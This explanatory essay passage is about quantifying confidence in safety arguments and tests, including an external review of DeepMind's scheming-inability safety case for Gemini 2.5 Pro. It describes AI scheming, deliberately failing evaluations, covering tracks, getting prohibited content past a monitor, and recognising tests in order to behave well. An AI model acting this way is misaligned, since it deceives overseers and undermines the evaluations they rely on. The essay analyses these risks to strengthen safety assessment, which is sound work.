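Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Assuming a one in 1,000 chance of error is not especially harsh on scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The safety argument for an American particle collider took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make it 0.3% likely to be flawed. The collider had run for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher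 Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, which shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

The same correction applies to the car detector. If its misses were independent, the tracker would lose a stopped car in about one in 800 million ordinary approaches. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are not independent, and that the detector would then overlook one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach. The overall rate is then about one in 100,000, or 8,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Refining the miss rate to another decimal place would hardly change this result.

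Extra uncertainty can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it when the risk is near 50%, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. A more serious problem is that P(X given not A) is often little better than a guess, and the combined estimate is nearly proportional to it. Ord and colleagues accept that it is the hardest term to estimate. Adding arguments that don't share the same flaw is the best way to reduce its effect. Ord and colleagues cite a later safety report on the Large Hadron Collider, which argues that any black holes would quickly decay, that stable ones probably couldn't shed their charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

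### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The evidence in a real safety case is more tangled than in these examples. In a 2025 safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing and being able to use facts about its own deployment. The model did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

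Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report how strongly they think the tests support each claim:

| Ability | Claim about the tests | Claim about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate support that the model lacks robust, top human-level stealth on these tasks | Weak support that it lacks such stealth in deployment |
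| Situational awareness | Moderate support that it doesn't reliably show the behaviours tested | Weak support that it lacks basic awareness in deployment |

Much of the gap comes from other explanations for the poor results. A model may be aware of its situation and still fail an awareness test because it uses tools badly or gives up too soon. It might also fail on purpose. The tests mostly cover single sessions, but a deployed system may keep memory between sessions or receive the relevant facts in its instructions.

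The tests also overlap. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. If each result favoured "lacks awareness" by a factor of two, eleven independent results would shift the odds 2,048-fold, but three would shift them only 8-fold. The reviewers found that two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other, it has to get prohibited content past a monitor.

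The reviewers also question whether severe harm requires such stealth. They point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a bad software release in 2012. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike outage is still a good counterexample to the premise that ordinary human oversight prevents severe harm, and better evaluations of stealth would not make that premise sounder.

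The review has limits too. DeepMind answered a question about the main claim and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers worked mostly from published documents. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions. DeepMind had itself listed many of the reviewers' objections, including deliberate underperformance and noisy human baselines.

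The reviewers considered likelihood ratios but published only verbal ratings. They explain that the inputs would have been highly subjective, that the tests overlapped, and that the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results carried over to deployment. These are good reasons not to publish a figure such as 14-fold. But a verbal rating is also hard to use, because nobody can tell whether "weak" support is enough, given the prior and the harm a mistake would do. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise for making them examine it from several angles, but did not find the ratings directly useful.

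### The dispute over numbers

Many practitioners share the reviewers' caution. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom took a negative view of quantitative methods. Only two of the 19 had used one on a real system. Eleven of the 13 critics knew of such methods but had never used them, so their view is weak evidence of how well the methods perform and better evidence of why people don't adopt them.

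Some interviewees feared that managers would trust an unfounded number, whereas without a number they would have to examine the argument. Others expected trouble defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator, or asked whom to believe when two assessors chose different inputs. Supplying the inputs also takes considerable work. One method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above it, so a safety case with 500 elements would need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers.

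The strongest criticism comes from an attempt to reproduce published worked examples of these methods. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway, who made the attempt, had little success and found some of the results implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Defenders reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating confidence formally because safety claims are rarely certain and expert judgement is unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about catastrophic risks. When people have to decide, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have only rough and contested probabilities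 to work with.

That is a good reason to use numbers, but not to trust the final one. Littlewood and Wright, who favour the Bayesian approach, warn that software which prints only a final probability can hide the odd behaviour they found. They had to work through the formulas to explain why 17,921 clean tests reduced confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a safer use, which is to try different numbers and see what changes.

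Assessors can use a combined estimate to check whether a disagreement affects the decision. Suppose a regulator needs a 25-fold shift, and two assessors put the validity doubt of the 520-prompt test at 1% and 30%. With clustered and half-memorised prompts, their shifts are 3.4-fold and 1.9-fold. Both are far too small, so the assessors can agree that the test is insufficient without settling their dispute. If all 520 prompts were fresh and unrelated, the shifts would be 39-fold and 2.4-fold. The decision would then depend on the validity doubt, so the assessors should investigate that next.

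The inputs also don't need to be as reliable for this use as they would for a published probability. Of the eight inputs in the full estimate, testers already know the number of prompts and the size of each family. They can measure the correlation within families and the share of memorised prompts, at least roughly. The safe and unsafe rates depend on what the decision-maker would accept. Expert judgement is hardest to replace for the remaining two, the prior and the validity doubt.

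### Which improvements add most weight

The same formula can compare ways to improve a test before anyone pays for them. The table starts from the full 2.7-fold estimate and assumes that every improved test also gives a clean result.

| Change to the test | Shift towards safe | Confidence from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7-fold | 73% |
| Ten times as many prompts of the same kind | 3.3-fold | 77% |
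| Validity doubt cut from 10% to 1% | 3.4-fold | 77% |
| Unrelated requests in place of rewordings | 4.8-fold | 83% |
| Fresh prompts in place of memorised ones | 5.0-fold | 83% |
| Fresh and unrelated prompts | 6.1-fold | 86% |
| Fresh and unrelated prompts, validity doubt of 1% | 39-fold | 98% |

Doubling the number of prompts would help as much as replacing the memorised ones, but adding more soon stops helping. With a validity doubt of 10%, no number of clean prompts could shift the odds more than about 6.1-fold. If some prompts are memorised, as in the original set, the shift peaks at roughly 1,700 prompts and then declines.

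Reducing doubt about the test's validity has little effect at first, because an unsafe model would pass 137 effective prompts a quarter of the time even if the test worked perfectly. Once the prompts are fresh and unrelated, the same reduction raises the shift in confidence from 6.1-fold to 39-fold. A developer with a small or repetitive test should therefore improve the prompts first, then spend the rest of the budget on checking that the test can catch an unsafe model.

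Running the test on a positive control, a model known to give harmful answers, addresses part of this doubt. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance that the grader cannot detect the harm and a 5% chance that the model recognises the test and behaves well. A convincing control would rule out the first possibility but not the second, leaving a doubt of about 5%. With fresh, unrelated prompts, the shift would rise from 6.1-fold to 11-fold. Further controls of the same kind would add little, and the developer would do better to study how the model behaves when it detects a possible test.

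The developer could also add a different kind of test, such as a red-team campaign that, when it works, breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose the campaign also has a validity doubt of 10%, independent of the doubt about the prompts. If it fails to break the model, the original 2.7-fold shift becomes 13-fold, and the 6.1-fold shift from better prompts becomes 29-fold.

If one cause could make both tests come out clean, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, the original shift rises only to 6.6-fold. The 6.1-fold shift falls to 5.8-fold. The second success slightly reduces confidence there, as in the examples from Littlewood and Wright, because the red team should sometimes break even a safe model. A second test should therefore differ from the first in the ways that could make both miss a problem. A red team that uses the same grader in a setting the model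 can recognise just as easily is a poor choice. Replaying real users' conversations and having people grade the answers would be better, because it changes both the grader and the cues that reveal a test.
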